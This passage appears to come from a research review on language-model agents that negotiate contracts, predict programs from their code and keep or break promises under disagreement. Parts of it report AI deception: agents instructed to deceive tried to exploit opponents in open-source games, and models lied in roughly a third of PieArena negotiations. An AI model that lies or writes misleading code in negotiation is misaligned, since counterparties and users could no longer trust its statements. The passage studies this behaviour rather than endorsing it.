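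The models still signed contracts readily under high uncertainty, but the terms were worse. In one environment, only 3 of the 9 pairings agreed on terms that would, on average, leave both parties better off than no deal. In another, 7 did. Across all environments, about 15% of the contracts would have left at least one side worse off even if both had kept them. A simple negotiating program, which started with high demands and lowered them as the deadline approached, reached better deals without revealing its private information.

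When the models negotiated contracts without extra guidance, they never included a contingency clause, such as one that reduces the next payment after a missed delivery or carries the shortfall forward. Sajja and colleagues calculated that such clauses could have made both parties better off. The models added them when prompted, but the resulting contracts were hardly any easier to keep. Perhaps the models could write contingency clauses but did not work out which ones would help.

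Better models might write better contracts. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studies supply-chain bargaining between parties with private information, and compares the models with a rational negotiator that uses Bayes' rule. It reports that more capable models captured more of the possible gains and were less likely to accept a contract that made them worse off. However, all three models in ContractSim were strong when Sajja and colleagues tested them, so general ability had not solved the problem by then.

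This matters more when agents disagree. Given their actual beliefs, A and B would lose the whole deal if they left out what happens when demand is low, whereas if they expected the same demand, they would sometimes lose useful insurance.

### Agents that read one another's code

If A lets a short program make its decision, B needs to know whether that program will pay. B could have a language model read the code and judge what it does, instead of comparing texts or searching for a proof.

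Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models can predict a program's behaviour from its code. They asked models whether each of 239 human-written programs for playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers had removed comments and revealing names, and 84% of the time when they had scrambled every name in the code. Models made more mistakes about programs that made random choices.

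An accuracy of 88% may not be enough for B, which needs to be 75% confident that A's program will pay before it joins. Suppose B is equally accurate at reading programs that would pay and programs that wouldn't. If half of the programs it encounters would pay, B should be 88% confident when it concludes that A's will, so it should join. If only a quarter would pay, B should be only 71% confident in the same conclusion, so it should not join. B would do worse against code written to mislead it.

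Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on Kimi K2 write programs for each other to read, then revise them after each of ten matches. They told some agents to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving anyone, and others to deceive when it helped. The last group tried to exploit their opponents most often, but did not substantially outperform them. In simulated competition between the three types, populations of either honest or deceptive agents could persist in the prisoner's dilemma. In a more complex game about collecting coins, agents told only to maximise their payoff displaced both.

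The agents' programs relied heavily on reading the opponent's code in the first match, then mostly reacted to what the opponent had done. Past behaviour may be easier to use than code, but B has no record of A's behaviour if they meet only once.

Lin and colleagues had a language model rewrite one agent's program in response to another's, using payoffs and software test results to improve the program. The method worked in several coordination games and in a task where agents gather food together. These experiments mainly tested whether agents could coordinate their plans, not whether they would honour an agreement they could profit by breaking.

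A proof would give B more certainty than a model's opinion would. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) describes programs that search for a proof, up to a set length, of how their opponent will play. Claude models wrote most of the paper's 159,000 lines of code in about two months. The code is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The results apply to programs in a small formal language, not to neural networks. A program that releases 2 when demand is low might be simple enough to write in such a language, even if the agent that negotiated it is not.

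### Whether the agents disagree about the world

In most of these experiments, the agents have little to disagree about except how the other will behave. Both players in CT-Bench see the same board, and Shi, Tewolde, Yao, Sistla and their colleagues all told the agents the payoff of every outcome. In ContractSim, the caterer knows about its supply risks and the customer does not, so they may make different forecasts, as may the players in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. But these differences come only from different information, and nothing in the design would make them persist if the agents shared what they knew.

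The hold-up game with the adaptable product does contain a small difference of opinion that unequal information cannot explain. Yao and colleagues asked each buyer how likely the seller was to adapt the product. Without a contract, Claude Opus 5.5 put the probability at 12% on average and GPT-6.1 Sol put it at 0%, although they had the same rules and neither knew which model it was facing. This suggests that different models can bring different priors to the same situation. But the question was about the other agent's behaviour, not the wider world, and the agents could not bet on it or write it into a contract.

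The closest experiment to A and B's problem is a licensing negotiation in *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a set of exercises adapted from business-school courses. Two sides negotiate over intellectual property whose value depends on whether it wins approval. Their private instructions give them very different probabilities of approval, and they may agree on a payment due only if it is approved. Like A's promise to B, such a payment can be worth more by the recipient's estimate than it costs by the payer's.

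This shows that researchers can build such a gap into a negotiation, but not what effect the gap has, because Zhu and colleagues did not vary it and their main ranking combines this scenario with others. The exercise also ends when the parties sign, so it does not test whether the losing side would pay. Because the probabilities are private, an agent that learned the other's figure might treat it as evidence and change its own, so the gap would count as a difference in priors only if it remained after both agents disclosed their figures.

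Disclosure would have to be honest, and *PieArena* gives some reason to doubt that it would be. Zhu and colleagues report lie rates of about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although xAI's models lied much less. An agent that can gain by exaggerating its confidence may well do so.

No experiment in this literature appears to directly vary agents' beliefs about the world and compare a binding joint plan with separate choices. The central question of whether such plans help language-model agents that keep disagreeing is therefore untested.

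The joint project would make a suitable test. Researchers could keep A's probability of high demand at 90%, vary B's, and have the agents tell each other their figures before they negotiate. They would then ask for both probabilities again, to check that the disagreement had survived. If B's probability is *p*, the smallest secured payment that should persuade it to join is

(3 − 4p) / (1 − p)

for any *p* below 75%. That is 1.5 when *p* is 60% and about 2.6 when it is 30%. At 75% or more, B should join without a promise. If the agents' deals did not follow this pattern, they would be missing gains that the theory says are available, or refusing them for some reason the theory leaves out.

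A second version could leave the payment unsecured and compare two groups of cases in which demand turned out to be low. In the first group, A and B agreed on the odds beforehand, so A owes the money through bad luck. In the second, they disagreed, and the low demand is evidence against A's forecast. If A paid less often in the second group, even with the same amount at stake, disagreement would be making agents less likely to keep promises, as well as more likely to make them.
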